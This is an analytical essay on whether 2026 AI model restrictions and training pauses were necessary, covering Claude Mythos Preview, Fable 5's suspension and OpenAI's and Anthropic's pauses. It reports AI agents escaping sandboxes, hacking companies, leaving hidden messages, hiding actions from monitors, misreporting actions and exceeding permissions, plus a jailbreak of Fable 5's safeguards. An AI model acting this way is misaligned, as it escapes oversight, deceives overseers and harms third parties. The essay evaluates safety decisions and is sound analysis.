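The detection tool offered little protection. It caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. If one article in a thousand is machine-written and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing, it will flag about 51 articles in every thousand, 50 of them written by people.

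Such weak detection also makes the absence of known misuse less informative. Suppose two opinions of GPT-2 initially seem equally likely to be right. The first gives a full release a 60 per cent chance of causing serious harm within a year, and the second gives it a 5 per cent chance. If a year passes without harm, the first opinion still has about a 30 per cent chance of being right. But if observers would notice such harm only a quarter of the time, and they notice none, that chance is about 46 per cent.

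These figures are invented, and a very large campaign would have been hard to miss. Nobody reported one after the November release, so a February release would probably have been harmless too. But there may have been small-scale deception that nobody traced to the model, and the months of warning may have helped.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to attack. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations received access. All these organisations were supposed to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

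OpenAI had mostly been guessing about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had test results for Mythos Preview. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous model.

Outsiders could not check much of this. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on the blog Schneier on Security, compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic had not told outsiders how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist, so they could not tell whether its successes were typical.

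Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated on 22 May, reports that security firms and Anthropic's own staff had checked 1,752 flaw reports that Claude Mythos Preview rated as serious. About 91 per cent described real flaws, and 62 per cent described flaws that the reviewers also considered serious.

Whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model depends on what attackers could already do without it. If public models were just as useful to attackers, the restriction protected nobody and kept a useful tool from many defenders. The dispute has therefore mostly been about how the model compares with public ones.

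### Finding the same flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes the best-known attempt to match Mythos Preview with cheaper models. His company, AISLE, ran the test and had an interest in the result because it sells its own AI system for finding flaws. For two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, AISLE isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

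Critics objected that isolating the code gave the answer away. A large project can have hundreds of thousands of files, and much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. AISLE's questions also hinted at what might be wrong. Fort acknowledges that the test did not cover the whole search, but he argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search before using a model. That may be true, but in this test people who already knew where the flaw was did the narrowing, so the small models had the benefit of hindsight.

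A reader, Chase Brower, found that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one recognised the repair every time. Three called the repaired code faulty in all three runs. A model that reports a flaw whenever someone asks about one would have passed AISLE's original FreeBSD test.

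Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tools to explore the code and told them which files to search, but not what was wrong. None of the models correctly identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. This is better evidence than AISLE's about what an attacker could have done with public models in April, because an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no one to isolate it first.

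Both tests are biased in Mythos Preview's favour in another way, because they use only flaws that it had already found. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had Mythos Preview scan curl's code in May, and the scan found one minor flaw. AISLE says its own system then found six that Mythos Preview had missed. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it is not typical either. But an attacker doesn't need to find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, because any serious unrepaired flaw may be enough.

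### Turning a flaw into an attack

Anthropic said its main worry was exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's models with others on tests that give a model a known flaw and require it to write the attack. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 since-repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model in the same set-up did so in any of them.

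A second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The standard version of the test switches off some of the defences that real software has, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would not necessarily work in a real attack. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models. However, academics and other outside researchers designed both tests, and ExploitBench's developers checked Anthropic's results.

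In AISLE's test, small models described how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but nobody had them build one, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could. Fort agrees that models like Mythos Preview stand out at writing sophisticated exploits. His stronger claim is that defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, which cheaper models can help with. If both claims are true, restricting Mythos Preview withheld more from attackers than from defenders.

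The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well models could break into simulated networks step by step. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulations. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public later in April, scored about as well on one of them, an attack on a company network with no active defences. The Institute's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was apparently weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

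The gap between Mythos Preview and public models depended on the task. It may have closed within weeks for breaking into a poorly defended network, but public models were still far behind at writing difficult exploits in late May, when GPT-5.5 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The case for restriction is much stronger if the concern is attackers who have found a flaw but lack the skill to exploit it.

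### Two releases as natural experiments

Sceptics treat the release of GPT-5.5 as a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without researchers arranging it. They argue that Mythos Preview could have been public if a model with similar scores could be public without a catastrophe.

This argument works for abilities that the two models shared, such as attacking an undefended network, but it barely applies to exploit writing, where they differed. GPT-5.5 also came out after Anthropic's partners had started repairing their software. Those repairs protect everyone who uses the software, much as other countries' work on the year 2000 bug may have protected Italy. The restriction might therefore be part of the reason for any calm that followed.

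Claude Fable 5 looks like a closer match. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. The difference is in the safeguards:

- Training made Fable 5 more likely to refuse dangerous requests.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked anything that looked like a possible attack, along with many harmless requests.
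- Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

Anthropic, the British institute, the American government and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. By the launch, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

Neither release made the full abilities of Mythos Preview publicly available. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, and Fable 5 was a strong model whose safeguards mostly blocked its most dangerous abilities. The release of Fable 5 can therefore show whether a filtered release was safe, but not what would have happened after an unfiltered one.

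### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), it required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

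The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no reported jailbreak had led to a harmful result.

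Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, someone using the Amazon technique gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and leaving Fable 5 available would have added very little danger.

AISLE made the same kind of argument about Mythos Preview, opposing a restriction because weaker models that were already available could do the same thing. Anthropic had reason to resist this argument in April and relied on it in June, but that isn't inconsistent, because the evidence was different. The weaker models matched Fable 5 on the one exploit in Amazon's report, while in May no other model in the same ExploitBench set-up had come close to Mythos Preview. But anyone who accepts such a comparison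 when it favours their side should also accept it when it doesn't.

The suspension also had an obvious milder alternative, which was to leave Fable 5 available while Anthropic trained a new classifier. That classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. A few days' notice might have helped too, since the company shut out Americans only because it couldn't separate them from foreigners in time. So the suspension was probably unnecessary, in the sense that a less drastic measure would have been enough.

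It is harder to say whether officials acted reasonably. They had a worrying report from a large technology company about a model that Anthropic itself described as too dangerous without safeguards. They may not have known on 12 June how well weaker models would do, but they could have asked Anthropic to run that comparison first. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which says the order gave no details of the security concern. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote only that his department had evaluated "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

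The government could still claim some results. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the stricter classifier and promised officials earlier access to future models. The suspension may have sped up these changes, but Anthropic had been working with the government for weeks before the order and might have agreed to them anyway.

Comparing attacks before, during and after the suspension would be a poor test of whether it was necessary. The model had been public for only three days, and a serious attack can take longer than that to prepare. GPT-5.5 and other capable models stayed available throughout. The filter also changed before Fable 5 returned, so few attacks in July would be evidence about the new safeguards rather than the old ones.

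### How many flaws were fixed in time

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start, and the value of that head start depends on how they used it. In the best single result, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic said in May that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it did not say how many had been fixed in total. There are better figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself has scanned more than a thousand open-source projects.

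| Date in 2026 | Flaws the model had reported | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The May count of fixes comes from Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith described to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later figures are from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic therefore probably knew of between 100 and 200 fixes in these projects by the time Fable 5 came out in June. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

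The comparison with tens of thousands of reports is a little unfair, because Anthropic had not yet told the maintainers about most of them. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws. Anthropic said that maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overwhelmed. Some had asked the company to slow down.

The first of these explanations no longer held by September, when the known fixes were still only about an eighth of the flaws disclosed by May. The second remains somewhat plausible. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's own list. VulnCheck also noted in September that Anthropic had updated the list in only two large batches. At the pace recorded between September and November, repairing the remaining flaws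 that Anthropic had made public would take more than seventy years, which suggests that the list is missing many repairs.

Over the same two months, the number of reports marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. If VulnCheck is right that other people were finding and fixing these flaws first, more of the software is safe than the list shows. But that would also mean people could find many of the flaws without Anthropic's help, and attackers may have been among them.

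Only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws are known to have helped attackers. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count is some evidence that these particular flaws were not very useful to attackers, but the programme was meant to let defenders repair flaws before anyone attacked, so it could also mean the programme worked. The count also leaves out attacks through flaws that Anthropic's models never reported, so it can't show what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview.

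The small number of fixes can support either side. A critic can say that the restriction bought time which defenders didn't use. A supporter can say that with so many flaws still open, giving everyone an exploit-writing tool in April would have been reckless. Both arguments depend on how quickly the partners repaired their own software, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### Filters, a shorter delay and wider access

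The filtered release in June is the strongest evidence that something milder than withholding could work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same in April. On 22 May the company said that no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 only eighteen days later, after doubling the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch.

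This suggests that the delay resulted partly from earlier choices, like the lockdown that the British government might have avoided by acting sooner. If Anthropic had assigned those extra people in January, the filters might have been ready in April. That is plausible but uncertain, since Anthropic would have had to foresee how capable the model would become.

Fable 5's filters also blocked many harmless requests, and the classifier that Anthropic added after the suspension blocked still more during routine programming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a change to the biology filter cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The original filter was evidently much broader than necessary. Still, users lose less by sometimes getting a weaker answer than by having no access to the model at all.

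A shorter delay without filters is harder to support. Ending the restriction in early May would have given attackers the full model after partners had found thousands of serious flaws but before most open-source maintainers had heard about the flaws in their code. It would have been safe only if attackers had little use for the extra exploit-writing ability, and no later release has tested that.

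Anthropic already gave vetted users access, so the question is whether it should have included more people from the start. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academic researchers and for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems, whose software the large technology firms were unlikely to check. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, including some in energy, water and healthcare. Adding them earlier might have protected hospitals and power grids sooner, but it would also have created more chances for the model to leak.

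Wider access would have helped open-source projects less than firms that fix their own code, because the projects were short of people to make repairs. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Much of the defensive work could therefore go ahead without Mythos Preview, which reduces the harm done by the restriction but also weakens the claim that defenders needed this particular model.

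As of November 2026, the record supports the view that the April restriction was reasonable given the evidence Anthropic had. No other model in the public tests could write exploits nearly as well, and Anthropic didn't have filters it trusted. Whether the restriction was necessary in the but-for sense is still open, because nobody has seen what happens when a model with those abilities is available to everyone without safeguards. From June, withholding such a model completely was probably no longer the least drastic option, because Fable 5 offered most of the model's other uses while largely blocking the dangerous ones.

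That judgement could change soon. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, which means late November at the earliest. If a developer releases one without strong safeguards, researchers will have a much closer comparison than GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, although defenders will have had at least seven months to prepare by then.

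## Pauses in AI development

A pause in AI development is harder to judge than a decision to withhold a finished model, because the pause delays the model whose danger is in dispute. When a company withholds a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, people can still test it.

The best-known proposal for a pause did not lead to one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed, including some leading AI researchers. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

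No AI catastrophe occurred during the six months of the proposed pause or in the three years after, so the world did not need the pause to get through that period. But few signatories had predicted a catastrophe by October 2023, and most were worried about later systems. The pause might also have changed little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Rivals still trying to match GPT-4 could have continued, because the letter covered only more powerful systems.

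### What a 2023 pause would have been for

Two writers argued about the proposed 2023 pause in a 2026 online discussion of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to test models for dangerous abilities and match its safeguards to the results. One of them, who supported such policies, thought in hindsight that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the later, more dangerous stage at which Anthropic's original policy implied stopping, because the earlier pause would have prevented a lot of useful safety research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe.

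The other writer, a critic of these policies, didn't think a short pause would have been useful in itself either. The writer thought the main reason to support one was that it would have made later pauses much more likely, and would have chosen to halt progress at roughly the level AI now seems likely to reach in early 2027.

So the two nearly agree about how a six-month pause would have affected the risk in 2023, but they disagree about its purpose. The pause was probably unnecessary if the aim was to make those months safer. If it was meant to prepare for a longer halt later, the safety of those months is irrelevant, and we have to ask whether one pause leads to another.

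The events of 2026 provide a little evidence on whether a pause in 2023 would have made later pauses easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work without a precedent from 2023, so short pauses by single companies didn't require one. OpenAI also paused twice within two months. Perhaps the first pause made the second easier, but another escape by one of its models came just before the second and is enough to explain it. None of these pauses was the global halt that the critic had in mind. A pause in 2023 could even have made later ones harder, because opponents could have cited six uneventful months as proof that the alarm was false.

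How much research a pause would have prevented depends on how long it lasted. Researchers could have spent six months studying GPT-4 without losing much. A pause of several years would have kept them from studying the stronger models that came later, but it might also have prevented more harm. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a durable, global and enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good company policies, though with major drawbacks.

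Who pauses also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. That is a fair request, because the first reason counts against a pause by one country but is much weaker if all countries stop.

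### The pauses of 2026

| Who paused | Danger cited | What stopped | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had hacked other companies, and a new model might have critical cyber abilities | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | A large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
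| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions | The model's release | Shelved, though OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, but safeguards below the standard it wanted | Pre-training of its next model | Due to start in January 2027 |

The August pause followed two discoveries at OpenAI. In July its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*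 (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. The rating means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tried a milder measure before its pause. Immediately after the attack, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored workloads one at a time as each became safe. The later pause went further, but eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls it "narrower than the word implies". For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to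 release. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

OpenAI's two-week pause is fairly easy to defend. The isolation and monitoring it had in July clearly weren't enough. It had been closely monitoring only the workloads it considered riskiest, and its agents had spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. The new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't. But engineers first had to build and extend these controls, so tightening them without pausing in early August would have meant training with weaker ones in the meantime. OpenAI hasn't explained, though, whether training that used no tools could have safely continued.

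The milder measures also require more resources than they seem to. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of those models' running time. A company concerned only with saving computing power might prefer an occasional two-week pause, although a pause offers no protection after it ends.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The obvious milder response would have been to stop only the affected run and fix the error.

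There is good evidence that correcting the original error alone would have left other runs exposed. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other across the barriers.

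However, the test agents were trying to escape, and an agent in ordinary training might never have looked for those routes. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. If so, monitoring might have caught another escape quickly enough. But METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that evaluated OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes by late October.

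OpenAI could also have cut off internet access for every run and kept training. It barred access when it resumed on 1 October, so doing this earlier might have saved several days. But the ban would have worked only if agents couldn't get around it, and the test agents had just found ways out.

The case for the September pause is stronger than the case for stopping only the affected run, though the public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. It is much less clear that the pause had to last 11 days or cover all of the most capable models.

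GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case, although some reports grouped it with the paused models. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI could compare the model's results with its predecessor's, which is better evidence than is available for most drastic decisions. The milder options were a limited release or further training, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Users could keep using the older model. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and if he is right, it was hardly a drastic intervention.

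Anthropic paused some training environments earlier in 2026. On 30 November it announced that it would delay pre-training, the first long stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. The company wanted to better protect the new model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters.

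Anthropic could have done this work while training went ahead. One good reason to finish the secure clusters first is that better security is no use once a thief has copied a model's weights. The case for waiting is weaker for alignment work that comes after pre-training, which could proceed on older models in the meantime. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests that the work was needed, but it doesn't show how many of those problems could have led to a theft, or whether training had to wait for the fixes. Some of the employees came from the pre-training team, so moving them would probably have slowed the model's development anyway.

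Neither company stopped selling new models. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced the delay. The 2026 pauses were short and easy to reverse, so a modest reduction in risk would justify them. A halt of several years would need much stronger evidence.

### Developers that carried on

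Other companies kept training while OpenAI paused, which looks like a natural experiment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at other developers in 2026. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a misconfigured test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Claude broke into three organisations.

Comparing the number of incidents at each company isn't enough to tell whether pausing helped. OpenAI paused because it had found serious problems, so it might later have more incidents than Google even if the pause prevented many.

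Companies also differ in how thoroughly they search for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, while Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. If two developers each have ten incidents, and one stops work to search its records and finds nine while the other carries on and finds two, the more careful developer will appear more than four times as dangerous.

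A pause at one company also affects the others. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and Brotli's maintainers issued updated versions, which also protect companies that never paused. A pause may also have harmful effects. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes companies under pressure from a competitor "breathing down their neck". If rivals speed up in response to a pause, their incidents are partly a result of the pause and can't show what would have happened without it.

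Companies could get a better comparison from their own work. OpenAI resumed workloads one at a time in the summer. If it had randomly chosen which of several equally risky workloads to resume first, it could have compared the number of unsafe actions in the early and late groups. The numbers would be small and the workloads would share some systems, but at least the riskiest ones would not all be in the same group. OpenAI instead moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, which was sensible but makes the groups hard to compare.

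### Running the same model again

Developers can also test some of these questions by rerunning the same model. A saved model is a file of numbers, so every copy starts a test in exactly the same condition. Engineers can give it the same task hundreds of times, with a safeguard switched on in half of the runs. Like the clock tests before 2000, this compares a system with itself, which is impossible with a historical decision.

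Suppose an agent escapes in 40 of 1,000 runs without a new network barrier and in 2 of 1,000 runs with it. The barrier prevents between 38 and 40 escapes per thousand runs, so when a run with the barrier ends safely, the probability that the barrier was necessary is about 4 per cent.

The same method could test milder responses to a real incident. After the September escape, engineers could restore the model, task and tools as they were, correct the configuration error, and rerun the task many times. If the agent hardly ever found another way out, correcting the error would probably have been enough for that run. OpenAI's published tests come close to this, but they measured what agents could do when asked to escape.

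OpenAI similarly paused access to another model in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, which was trained to work on tasks for a long time, failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests. Developers can run such tests on the old model, the retrained model, and the old model with extra monitoring to see which change prevents the failures.

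Developers can even repeat part of the training. OpenAI hoped to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra from its base model. If a version trained with different rewards is more honest, that will suggest that the later training caused the problem and that the company could have avoided it without giving up the model. But full training runs are expensive, so developers will rarely have more than a few to compare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Even if the tests match real use perfectly, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 failures in a million real tasks. The system card also reports signs that models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would make a safeguard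 look unnecessary.

Some failures build up slowly between many agents, like the months of notes on the message board, and a short test of one agent would miss them. Engineers who switch off a safeguard to see whether it matters have to do so on an imitation network, because testing the agent on real companies would be reckless. The imitation may leave out the weakness that the agent would have used.

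Above all, a pause affects more than the saved model. Criminals learn from what other people publish, rivals may speed up or slow down, and governments may pass laws or decide that the companies are handling the problem. A developer can use the saved model to establish that a barrier would have stopped its agent in September. It has no saved copy of these other groups, so it can't establish whether its pause encouraged Anthropic to delay pre-training in November.

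### Disasters that nobody has observed

People who argue for a long pause usually say that AI might kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Nobody has observed such a disaster, so there is no record of how often continued development leads to one. Humanity has survived years of steady progress in AI, but this doesn't show that a pause was unnecessary.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom explained the problem with that reasoning in a 2010 paper on what they call the anthropic shadow. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the company.) People can only look back on a past they survived. Suppose that half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. People would survive on the 500 planets that had no catastrophe and on about 50 of those that did. Only about 9 per cent of the surviving populations would have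 a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50 per cent.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees that this undermines the historical record, arguing that our own survival is part of the evidence. Suppose the people on one planet think it equally likely that catastrophes hit half of all planets or only one in a hundred, and there have been none in their own history.

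- Under the dangerous theory, 550 planets in 1,000 have survivors and 500 of them have a clean history.
- Under the safe theory, 991 have survivors and 990 of them have a clean history.

If these people take their existence for granted and consider only planets with survivors, a clean history is almost as likely under the other theory (91 per cent) as under the safe theory (nearly 100 per cent). They should then give the safe theory a probability of about 52 per cent. If they also count the planets where everyone died, a clean history is about twice as likely under the safe theory, and the probability of that theory rises to 66 per cent.

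Thomas's side of the argument seems clearly stronger for AI pauses. Everyone who judges the pauses of 2026 was already alive when the pauses began, and could have died. They have no more reason to ignore their survival than a mountaineer who returns safely from a climb.

A few months without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about the risk of continuing AI development, because they are likely whichever side is right. Suppose one person thinks that continuing without a pause has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next month, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should, after a month with no pause and no catastrophe, still give the more worried view a 49.5 per cent chance. After ten such years at constant risks, the figure would be about 9 per cent. But the risks will change as the models do, so ten safe years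 with weaker systems are poor evidence about a much stronger one.

Smaller failures are more useful because people survive them and can investigate. An agent that breaks out and hacks a company is a bit like the 800 tonnes of embankment missing at Toddbrook. It shows that some of the steps towards a worse accident are possible, but people still have to judge how many steps remain.

### Writing it down first

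If a few quiet months followed a pause, supporters could say the pause had worked and critics could say it had been unnecessary, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. An incident doesn't settle the matter either. Another OpenAI model reached the internet in September, about three weeks after the company restarted its large run. A supporter can conclude that the August pause was too short, and a critic can conclude that pausing doesn't help.

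Both sides could avoid this by saying beforehand what they expect. A useful record, which the company would date and lodge with an outsider, would include:

- the danger, and the chance of it over a stated period if work simply continued
- the same chance with a full pause and with each milder option
- what staff expect to find during the pause, and which findings would show that a milder option was enough
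- what rivals will probably do
- the conditions for starting again

Most of these forecasts are about courses the company won't take, so nobody can check them directly, but the expected findings can be checked within weeks. Suppose that before the September tests a supporter of the full pause had given an 80 per cent chance that agents would find other routes to the internet, while someone who wanted to stop only the affected run had said 20 per cent. The agents did find other routes. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should then have given the supporter's view an 80 per cent chance. One such result is weak evidence about anybody's judgement, but developers could collect dozens in a year. Hindsight bias also can't alter a dated forecast.

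OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, had already committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so OpenAI didn't invent that reason afterwards. The framework gave no estimate of what a pause would achieve. A rule like this can also give a company a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. According to GovAI, Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause. A forecast that doesn't automatically trigger a pause gives staff less reason to distort it, but it also leaves the company free to ignore it.

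OpenAI has since proposed that staff make a structured argument for safety before each major training run. Its guidelines, as thezvi describes them, include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. thezvi wants companies to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Because attempts are more common than successes, this would give forecasters more results to check their predictions against.

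Outsiders need to see the records too. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent people with access similar to that of employees, though thezvi complains that the labs have not granted the full access they promised. These evaluators could hold sealed forecasts and confirm what staff knew at the time.

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that it can't build AI safely. This kind of record would make that promise more credible. As thezvi points out, Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice if it can't build AI safely. Pre-training is due to start in January 2027, so in early December there was still time to write down what the extra six weeks should achieve and which test results would lead to a further delay.
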